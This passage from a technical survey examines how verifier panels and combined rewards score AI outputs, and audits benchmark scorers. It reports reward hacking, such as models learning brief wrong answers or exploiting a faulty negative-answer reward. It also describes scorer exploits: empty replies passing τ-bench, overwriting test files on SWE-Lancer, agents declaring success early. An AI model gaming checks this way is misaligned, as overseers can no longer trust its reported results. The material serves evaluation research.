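Shu had seven models write 3,241 programs for short Python problems. Seven other models judged each program correct or incorrect without running it. The reference verdict came from a full test suite. Shu also tried an executable signal, which ran about the first 20% of each problem's tests and accepted the program if it passed them.

| Method | Agreement with the full test suite |
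|---|---|
| Accept every program | 80.4% |
| Majority of seven verifiers | 82.4% |
| Majority, with the signal replacing a random verifier | 84.3% |
| Majority, with the signal able to overturn 4–3 votes | 85.6% |
| Best single verifier | 87.2% |
| Executable signal alone | 87.6% |

Because about four in five programs were correct, the panel did only two points better than accepting everything. It beat six of its seven members, whose average accuracy was about 74%, so voting was much better than picking one at random. But a verifier that rejected 52.6% of the programs had the same vote as the best one, which rejected 10.5%. An evaluator with enough labelled examples to identify the best verifier would have done better to use it alone. Shu identified the best verifier in hindsight, on the same programs, but its lead of about seven points over the runner-up is too large to attribute to luck.

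The executable signal's tests came from the full suite, so it could never reject a program that the reference accepted. Few real verifiers have this advantage. Separately written tests could wrongly reject programs as well as wrongly accept them.

Adding the signal to the panel helped less than using it alone because one vote rarely decides a majority. Replacing one of seven votes can change the result only when the vote is 4–3, as it was for 16.2% of programs. Replacing a random verifier with the signal raised accuracy on those programs by 11.2 points, or 1.8 points across all programs. The panel's effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, so an evaluator who looked only at correlation would have concluded that the signal was useless.

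Changing a single vote would not have corrected most of the panel's mistakes. In 370 of its 569 errors, at least five verifiers agreed on the wrong verdict. When at least five verifiers agreed, the panel still accepted 39.1% of the incorrect programs.

The arithmetic of close votes applies only to majority voting. Under S, each verdict changes the score regardless of the others. Shared errors also affect S, because they affect a mean as much as a majority.

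In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program around a correct counting formula. Four of the seven verifiers rejected it, one after making a mistake in its own derivation. The tests, whose results don't depend on how convincing the reasoning looks, accepted it. The test signal helped because it was right on 81.7% of the close cases, compared with 62.1% for the panel, even though it tended to fail on programs that the panel also found hard. Shu found this overlap by reassigning the signal's errors to programs at random. The shuffled signals gained 14.6 points on close votes, more than the real one.

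### Averages over the steps of a run

Some evaluators combine one verifier's judgments of successive steps instead of several verifiers' judgments of a result. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model works on a task and a stronger one takes over when failure looks likely. A rule-based verifier scores each proposed action from 0 to 1. The paper uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether these scores distinguish successful runs from failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If two successes score 0.6 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.5 and 0.3, the success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

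| Benchmark | Task | Average step score, successful runs | Average step score, failed runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Python problems | 0.620 | 0.336 | 0.856 |
| TextWorld | Household tasks described in text | about 0.63 | about 0.51 | about 0.78 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line engineering | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.508 |

Hemadri and colleagues averaged step scores on TextWorld too, so averaging can't fully explain the near-chance result on TerminalBench. The verifiers also relied on very different evidence. On HumanEval+, the largest component of the score comes from running the code on a quick test. The TerminalBench verifier searches the terminal output for phrases such as "all tests passed" or "command not found" and scores the type of command, without running anything itself. A series of valid commands that solve the wrong problem can therefore score well throughout.

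Averaging may still have hidden a useful signal. Suppose a run has 50 steps that each score 0.40, except that in failed runs one disastrous step scores 0.10. The mean falls by only 0.006, which is close to the observed difference of 0.008 and small enough for ordinary variation between runs to obscure. The lowest step score would separate the same runs perfectly. The published averages are compatible with both weak signals and useful signals hidden by averaging. Rescoring the runs by their lowest or last step would help to distinguish the two, since weak signals would stay near chance under those rules too.

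Removing the verifier's scores from the program that decides when to call the stronger model lowered one small model's success on TerminalBench from 95.7% to 90.6%. The drop might mean that the individual scores hold information that the mean loses, but the program also called the stronger model less often, on 2.2% of steps instead of 16.3%, which would probably have lowered success anyway.

The TerminalBench rules would also be easy to game. An agent that declares the task complete gets 0.55 if the terminal shows no evidence either way, and 0.68 if it shows a clean prompt. Both are well above 0.406, the average for steps in successful runs, so an agent rewarded for its mean score could gain by declaring success early. Hemadri and colleagues avoid relying on the mean by using the step scores as one of several inputs to a trained model.

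### Averaging to rank, agreement to accept

In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the way to combine verdicts depends on the decision. The verifier is a language model that checks a maths solution twice. A forward pass follows the argument from the premises to the conclusion, and a backward pass starts from the conclusion and checks whether the problem supports it. Both passes can run Python, and each ends with a verdict and a level of confidence that the solution is correct.

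They average the two confidences for each candidate solution and choose the candidate with the highest average. They accept a solution without revision only if both passes judge it correct. They explain this briefly, calling the average "sufficient for selection" and the second rule conservative, but the differences between the two decisions suggest a fuller reason.

Choosing a candidate only requires ranking the solutions. One must be chosen even if all are poor, and a verifier that lowers every score equally doesn't change the ranking. Requiring both passes to succeed would leave many candidates tied. Accepting a solution, however, requires judging it on its own. If the forward pass gives 95% confidence and the backward pass 30%, the average is about 63%, so a 50% cut-off would accept a solution that the backward pass rated as probably wrong.

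A false acceptance ends the process with a wrong answer, while a false rejection only leads to another revision. Because the rule lets a single rejection decide, it will send back some correct solutions.

Those false alarms matter more when fewer solutions are still wrong. On problems from China's university entrance exam, the first round of revision corrected 40.3% of the answers and spoiled 1.8%. Only a rejection triggers revision, so each spoiled answer had first been wrongly rejected. The third round corrected 2.6% and spoiled 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two rules on the same decision, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

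### Selecting for shared errors

Averaging verifiers' scores reduces noise, which makes a panel more accurate on ordinary outputs but offers limited protection against an optimiser. Each verifier's error has a part shared by the whole panel and a part specific to that verifier. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the shared part accounts for 60% of a single verifier's error variance. Averaging five verifiers leaves that part unchanged and shrinks the individual part from 40% to 8% of the original variance, so shared errors make up 88% of the remaining variance. To the extent that a developer selects for error by keeping the output with the highest mean score, they select almost entirely for errors the verifiers share.

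Suppose the developer chooses among equally good outputs and the errors follow a normal distribution. The panel then overrates the winner in proportion to the standard deviation of its errors, and using five such verifiers instead of one reduces that standard deviation by only 18%. The panel would therefore overrate the best-scoring of 500 outputs about as much as one verifier would overrate the best-scoring of 100.

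Measured correlation can understate how often verifiers fail together, because researchers estimate it from ordinary outputs, which seldom contain anything similar to the code-like strings that deceived the Gaia2 verifier. If every verifier on a panel accepts such strings, the bound for independent checks doesn't apply, and the panel is no safer against them than one verifier.

Tests with fixed pools of answers show that selection alone can expose a weak verifier. Zhang and colleagues had every verifier choose from the same solutions to school maths problems. With EurusPRM-Stage2, a reward model that scores individual steps, accuracy fell from 66.0% with 32 candidates to 57.5% with 128. Lifshitz and colleagues tested a panel of verifiers on competition maths with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The panel's accuracy kept rising, reaching 69% with 256 candidates, while a single reward model levelled off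 at about 61%. This is good evidence that a varied panel can withstand moderate selection. But the model that wrote the answers had not been trained on the panel's votes, so any mistakes among the 256 candidates were ones it would have made anyway.

The use of several models to resist optimisation predates these panels. Lifshitz and colleagues trace it to work by Coste and others (2023) and Eisenstein and others (2023) on ensembles of reward models that learn from the same data but start from different random seeds. These models can disagree where the data leave the answer open, which is a useful warning, but a flaw in the data is likely to mislead all of them. Later panels combine models from different developers. This removes some common causes of error, but Kohli and Shu's effective vote counts show that many remain.

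Hu and colleagues used a panel's verdicts for training. A model trained on the majority of five verdicts scored 0.643 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.613 for one trained on single verdicts, at 4.9 times the verification cost. Both trained on the same stored set of candidate answers, so neither could generate new answers and learn which ones fooled all five verifiers.

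## Training experiments with combined rewards

Reinforcement learning lets a model find answers that its verifiers wrongly reward, because the model writes new answers at every step, software scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the experiments below, developers combined several rewards into one score, as S does, and checked whether the model got better at the task or only collected the easiest rewards.

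### From several rewards to one update

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. The software adds up each response's rewards and converts the total into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

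A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is called group normalisation. If every response in a group gets the same total reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Normalisation discards how far one run's reward exceeds another's. Suppose S is the reward and a group consists of the careful run from the worked example, which scores 0.34, and the hasty run, which scores 0.40. Their advantages are −1 and 1, and would be the same if the hasty run had scored 0.50.

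A small weight can therefore have a large effect. Suppose all eight runs in a group finish every item and pass every verifier. P and V are then the same for all of them, so any difference in S comes from rework. After normalisation, the update is as strong as if rework had been the only reward. Rework would therefore have the most influence on training once the agent was doing well on everything else. No published experiment seems to have tested this with a rework signal, but the same problem has occurred in experiments with brevity rewards.

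### Different profiles with the same total

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call the list of a response's separate rewards its reward profile. When the rewards have equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both earn one point, so the update treats them the same. They call this profile aliasing. It leads to what they call shortcut lock-in, in which the model learns the easy rewards first and then succeeds on the hard one too rarely to learn from it.

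Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with three equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer, the required layout and length. Responses of up to 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words) earned the full length reward, which fell to zero at 3,000 tokens, where the software cut responses off. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. By subtraction, the layout and length rewards together rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2, as the model learned to write wrong answers that were short and neatly laid out.

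After training with equally weighted rewards, the model's average accuracy on three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same rewards.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each reward, it multiplies three factors and then rescales the products so the weights average 1. The first factor is larger when the reward's average is below the others', the second when the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and the third when the reward has stopped improving. Suppose correctness averages 0.10 while layout and length average 0.95. With the published settings, the first factor alone gives correctness a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each. A wrong answer that satisfies both easy rewards then earns about 0.4, while a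 correct answer that satisfies neither earns about 2.6.

Qwen3-4B reached 60.7% with AMRP, but only 45.9% with fixed weights of 1.5 for correctness and 0.75 for each of the two easy rewards. With those fixed weights, a wrong answer that earned both easy rewards still scored the same as a correct answer that earned neither.

The effect was larger on questions that required cited sources. On one set of long-form questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.7 for correctness before training, 14.8 after training with equal weights and 65.3 with AMRP. In one example, the retrieved documents named Rob Davies, the person the question asked for. The model cited the right document and fluently described a government department but did not give his name.

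AMRP has no information about which reward matters, so it raises the weight of whichever one is lagging. If that reward is faulty, AMRP will push the model towards the fault. In a third task, where rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together, the gain over equal weights was only about half a point. The reward model used in training for that task also scored the results, so the test couldn't have revealed gaming of that model.

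It is also unclear how much of the damage came from summing the rewards. Yuan and colleagues kept the equal weights but switched from GRPO to PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, and accuracy was 54.3%, close to where it started. The collapse to 37.5% therefore depended on how GRPO used the sum. Most of these results come from single runs, and AMRP's own accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across settings, so differences of a few points mean little.

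### When the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this result for a simplified setting with two all-or-nothing rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The model being trained can ignore both rewards, choose an easy behaviour or choose a hard one. The easy behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary reward with probability η. The hard behaviour earns both with probability η, and otherwise earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ.

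If the developer adds the two rewards, the easy behaviour's expected total is higher by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ).

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy behaviour earns an average combined reward of 1.10 and the hard one 1.01. Li and colleagues show that GRPO's expected updates then make the easy behaviour almost certain, even if the model starts out strongly favouring the hard one. The same holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. If the developer's real priorities are 90% correctness and 10% brevity, the trained model scores 0.19 on them when it could have scored 0.83.

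In this example, the hard behaviour becomes more common at first because both behaviours beat doing nothing, so the true value rises before it falls. A developer who stopped training early would see only the improvement. For some values of η and ρ, the takeover takes about a million steps, far more than any of the real training runs here.

The theorem doesn't cover S, whose weights are unequal, but unequal weights offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct, but two are brief. Each brief response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001, so on problems this hard, a smaller weight doesn't weaken the training toward brevity.

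Li and colleagues tested this with a brevity reward for responses under 200 tokens and, separately, with a deliberately faulty reward for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after 500 steps. A problem counts as "solved" if at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Reward | Solved, brevity | Average tokens | Solved, negative answers | Share of answers negative |
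|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Each reward normalised, then added | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Gate on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

At nine tokens, the model was writing an answer with no working. The untrained model solved only 7.6%, but its responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut many of them off. The 22% is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned any maths.

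The 0.9 and 0.1 weights kept this model from exploiting the negative-answer reward, but not the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and it ended up exploiting the reward at every weight, though lower weights delayed this.

Taking the lower of the two rewards also gave no protection. Under this rule, brief wrong answers and long correct answers both get zero reward, so training does not reinforce working through a problem, and almost the only answers it rewards are lucky short guesses. This limits the case for gates in the worked example. A gate on security works if the agent can write secure code and still do the task, but a gate that required zero rework would reward only agents that got everything right the first time, and training might then favour easy guesses over careful work.

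The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With a primary reward R_P, an auxiliary reward R_A and a positive constant λ, the training reward is

R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. The model was about five points less accurate than one trained on correctness alone, but its responses were 44% shorter.

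The results for programming were similar. When Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, Qwen3-4B solved 35.0% of problems, compared with 59.3% when rewarded for correctness alone and 59.5% with TAG. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, 91% of the model's programs exited almost immediately and it solved 10.8% of problems, compared with 58.5% with TAG.

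TAG can also choose which reward to use as the gate, though developers who already know which reward matters don't need this procedure. It trains the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward that changes the model's outputs least, on the theory that shortcuts differ greatly from a model's normal behaviour. It picked correctness every time, and the auxiliary rewards changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much. But the procedure would select a reward that every response already earns, because such a reward would produce no advantages and so wouldn't change the model.

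Rubric-based training, in which a response earns credit for each of several criteria, has the same structure. Rubric Dropout, one defence, randomly leaves criteria out of the reward so that the model can't rely on them. Li and colleagues tested it with correctness, brevity and negative answers rewarded together. Both the equal sum and Rubric Dropout kept only 4% to 5% of the accuracy achieved by training on correctness alone, while TAG kept 82% with the smaller model and 90% with the larger. Even if Rubric Dropout leaves out a criterion half the time, the model still earns reward for meeting it the rest of the time.

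Both papers say that a sum of rewards can fail even when each reward is meaningful. Layout and speed are meaningful in the sense that developers want them, but it is debatable whether the sum is at fault. A developer who rewards brevity wants brief correct answers, but the reward is given for any brief answer, including a wrong one. TAG works by correcting this mismatch. One could equally say that the brevity reward was badly specified and that adding it to another reward exposed the flaw.

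### A linear reward in a search agent

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes the collapse of a search agent trained with a five-component reward. Verma reports that the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, though the run was not part of a controlled comparison.

Verma calls this the linear-reward collapse and answers it with a reward gated on correctness. The gate uses a function known as SiLU or Swish,

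x / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. A smooth gate can give a partly correct answer some of the auxiliary reward, while a hard threshold gives all of it or none.

Verma found that training collapsed when the reward was answer accuracy alone, measured by overlap with a reference answer, but not when the other components were included. Without rewards for behaviour, the agent called its tools excessively. Verma worked alone with one or a few graphics processors, so these findings need replicating, but they are a useful contrast to experiments in which the auxiliary reward only caused problems.

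### Whether to normalise before adding

Normalising rewards before adding them gives a different result from adding them first, because group normalisation is non-linear. This differs from a fixed panel's verdicts, which can be averaged and weighted in either order with the same result. The evidence conflicts on whether it is better to normalise rewards first or add them first.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards that each pay 0 or 1. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation from the one above.) GRPO gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the second response earned both rewards. GDPO's sums are −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41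 and 1.41 in the second. GDPO then rescales these advantages across the whole batch of prompts to keep them in a stable range.

GDPO's advantages reflect the size of a response's lead, but the method doesn't fully solve profile aliasing. If one response is correct but long and the other is brief but wrong, each gets 0.71 for one reward and −0.71 for the other, so both advantages are zero.

In five runs on a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its calls correctly, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition maths with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a high-school competition, were as follows:

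| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods lost accuracy, but GDPO lost less. Liu and colleagues describe the training curves for a smaller model, where both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell at first. Changing the order therefore doesn't stop a model from learning the easy reward first. Halving the weight on the length reward also made almost no difference.

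The fourth row of the table is equivalent to TAG with λ = 1. It adds a correctness reward to a length reward given only for correct answers, so the total is 0, 1 or 2. This is twice TAG's reward, and normalisation removes the factor of two. The rule helped in both groups' experiments, but far more with Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens than with a limit of 4,000. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of three points is about one problem.

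Yuan and colleagues' results also favour normalising rewards before combining them. With equal weights on their maths task, GDPO reached 52.5% and GRPO 37.5%. But with AMRP's adaptive weights, GRPO did better, reaching 60.7% to GDPO's 57.2%, so better weights may solve the same problem as GDPO.

The strongest evidence against normalising each reward before adding is in the fifth row of the table of Li and colleagues' results. MO-GRPO, which normalises rewards this way, collapsed along with the ordinary sum. That comparison didn't include GDPO, but the two methods are closely related. The advantages in every group already sum to zero, so GDPO's final rescaling multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same number without changing their proportions. The scale can still matter, since Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without that step. Verma also logged four GDPO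 runs and calls the method "the per-channel idea that failed".

A small calculation suggests how both sides could be right. It uses a group of eight responses, of which one is correct but long, six are brief but wrong, and one is long and wrong.

| Response | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Brief but wrong (each of six) | 0.38 | 0.20 |
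| Neither | −2.65 | −2.11 |

Normalising first gives the correct answer more than four times the credit of a brief wrong one, because correct answers are rare in this group. If six responses were correct but long and one was brief but wrong, the wrong one would get 0.91 and each correct one 0.20. The method gives more credit to whichever success is rarer. This helps when a model already reliably earns the easy reward and seldom earns the hard one, but it does harm when the rare behaviour is a shortcut the model has just discovered, such as giving a negative answer, which Qwen3-4B did only 0.5% of the time before training.

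How often one response can earn both rewards probably matters too. A limit of 4,000 tokens allows many correct solutions, while a limit of 200 rules most out. In Li and colleagues' simplified model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can retain the hard behaviour once η exceeds about 0.18, but GRPO can't at any η below 1.

The number of rewards also differs. Normalising each reward before combining them gives every reward that varies within a group the same spread. Correctness therefore supplies about half the signal when there are two rewards, and about a fifth when there are five, as in Verma's search agent. That could explain why Verma's runs failed, but so could other settings. Liu and colleagues' programming results may show the same dilution. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rate fell by between 0.2 and 3.3 points on all four benchmarks,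 while GRPO's rose on three. Both methods produced fewer bugs with the third reward.

To settle the dispute, someone would have to train one model on one set of problems and vary only the order of operations, the length limit and the number of auxiliary rewards. Each combination would need several runs with matched step sizes. If the calculation above is right, normalising first should do better with a loose limit and a single auxiliary reward, and its lead should shrink or reverse with a tighter limit or more auxiliary rewards.

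For a panel of verifiers, the choice would decide how much each rejection counts. Suppose that of eight runs, the security verifier rejects one and the style verifier rejects four others. If the developer averages the verdicts into V before normalising, all five rejected runs have V = 1/3 and lose the same amount. If the developer normalises each verifier separately, a security rejection lowers a run's score about one and a half times as much as a style rejection. The security rejection counts more only because it is rarer, so an equally rare complaint about naming would count just as much. This example is a calculation, and none of these experiments trained a model on a panel's verdicts both ways.

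### Scores used only for evaluation

Profile aliasing affects evaluation as much as training, because it results from adding the scores together. If Yuan and colleagues had ranked their versions of Qwen3-4B by the mean of the scores for correctness, layout and length, the untrained model would have scored 46.0, the AMRP version 66.8 and the equal-weights version 75.4. The equal-weights version would have ranked above the other two even though it had lost a third of its accuracy. A version trained with another adaptive method would have come first with 80.7, and it was also less accurate than the untrained model.

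Shortcut lock-in doesn't carry over to evaluation in the same way, because it needs many rounds of updates. Evaluation also doesn't inflate small weights. A component with a weight of 0.05 can move the score by at most 0.05, however little the other components vary. Selection falls between training and evaluation. If a developer keeps the best of many runs and most of them tie on progress and verifier results, rework determines which run is kept, however small its weight.

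An evaluator may also see the effects of optimisation pressure in a model they did not train. Developers commonly reward format, brevity and passing tests, so the model may already have habits that raise a score built from similar parts.

It is harder to say how often such habits appear in agents because, apart from Verma's search agent and the tool-calling runs, these experiments used single responses to maths problems, questions and short programming tasks. Many of the auxiliary rewards were easy for almost any response to earn. In S, task progress is the signal most likely to be such a reward if the agent keeps its own task list, because marking an item complete takes less work than satisfying a verifier and progress has the largest weight.

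## Audits of benchmarks and records of real runs

Constructed tasks can't show how reliable the scorers in everyday use are, so auditors have checked those scorers in two ways. Some give a published scorer work they know is wrong and see whether it passes, which requires no agent. Others search records of runs for agents that exploited a weak scorer. The two methods can give different answers, because a scorer may have a flaw that no agent ever finds.

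Scorers can also reject correct work. Most audits look mainly for one kind of error, so finding none of the other kind means little.

### Wrong work that passes

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, which requires the score to correctly reflect whether the agent succeeded. Seven had flaws in task validity, which requires a task to be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability under test.

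One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer checks that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that returns empty responses doesn't change the database, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

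Zhu and colleagues say that such flaws can distort estimates of performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are what an agent built to exploit the scorer could get. The figure for KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, comes from programs that an AI system had already written. The benchmark's tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout, and they overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

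In these cases the agent passes without doing the task properly. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) instead looked at runs that do the task and also change something nobody asked for. Abrich edited the benchmarks' reference solutions, ran them, and inspected the stored data separately before calling the official scorer.

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three. Abrich repeated the last one, so one colleague got two requests, and the run still passed. Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks. The repeat added a write to the database in 15 of them, and the tests accepted six of those 15. The other 33 runs also passed, but their repeats added no write. The 15 tasks are variants of five templates, and variants of a template nearly always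 got the same verdict, so it is safer to say that the tests for two of the five templates accept duplicates.

WorkArena, where agents fill in forms in office software, did worse. Its scorer passed all 36 runs in which the agent also filled in a field outside the task. Abrich planned 84 such comparisons, but technical problems spoiled the other 48. The scorer relies on a flag in the web page to detect changes to other fields, and submitting the form usually erases that flag. Calling the scorer after every field entry caught 16 of 24 edited runs. It missed the other eight, in which the extra entry came last and was in a text field or a link to another record.

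Neither scorer wrongly accepted missing or incorrect work in 261 runs. They rejected 252, and the other nine were correct anyway because the omitted field already had the right value. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the scorers' code, so the contrast with the unrequested changes partly reflects where Abrich looked for failures. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions, though the code and evidence are public.

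A score like S could make side effects of this kind worse, because cancelling the duplicate request would count as rework. Three published training methods that use AppWorld's tests as a reward would give full reward to a run that sends the duplicate. That reward would neither encourage nor discourage sending duplicates.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested official scorers more systematically. They took 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and made near-misses for each by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one detail. They also made harmless variants that should pass.

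| What the τ²-bench scorer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rejected doing nothing and every near-miss | 89 |
| Rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Couldn't tell a correct run from doing nothing | 24 |

The scorer therefore accepted at least one wrong run on 57 of the 146 tasks, or 39%. On the 33 tasks in the middle row, it caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. It never rejected a harmless variant. The 24 tasks in the last row are all airline tasks whose correct solution changes nothing in the database. Zhu and colleagues had found the same weakness in τ-bench.

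On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. This is weaker evidence because the alterations were generic, such as raising a number by 10% or cutting off the end of a file, and some may not have broken the solution. Zhang and colleagues also left out half of the 66 tasks, mostly because the reference solution didn't pass in their environment.

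In a similar check of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, the tests rejected correct fixes with one line removed on every task that gave stable results. But agents' mistakes seldom look like that. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found 26 of the 500 problems had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

### Correct work that fails

Some wrong rejections come from benchmarks going out of date. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, lowering one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

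The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the original programmers, who wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. The remaining seven had other faults.

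The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, although a problem that o3 solved every time is unlikely to have tests that reject most correct solutions. Tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among those 362, because models pass those problems. The audit was therefore likely to find tests that reject correct solutions but likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones.

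The choice of denominator may also explain an apparent disagreement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, once described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as "relatively low". The rate can be low across the whole benchmark even if more than half of the problems that models fail are faulty. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Overly strict tests lower scores and also favour agents that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a reference to the software release that introduced the parameter the tests required. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes from memory. An evaluator who includes such tests in V is partly measuring what the model remembers.

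OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July because of an audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 broken. The main fault was tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The first review found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or descriptions that left out requirements or misled the agent.

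Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the audit makes the higher score look suspicious. If 200 tasks are broken, an agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, but only about 30 of the broken tasks had tests that mainly checked too little. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, and at most 69 had that fault. Some passes must have come on tasks that the auditors thought would reject valid work. The model might have guessed or remembered the missing details, or the auditors might have judged some sound tasks too harshly.

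Verifiers written by language models also often reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues had models write new verifiers for Terminal-Bench without seeing a solution, and the verifiers from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A panel of such verifiers could give good work a high V.

### Tests passed and changes merged

A code change can work correctly and still fall short because other engineers would find it hard to maintain. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests on 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and found that none could be merged without further work.

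Only four of the 15 pull requests had passed the tests, although the result is often quoted as a gap between 38% and zero. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models wrote for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. To measure the maintainers' inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

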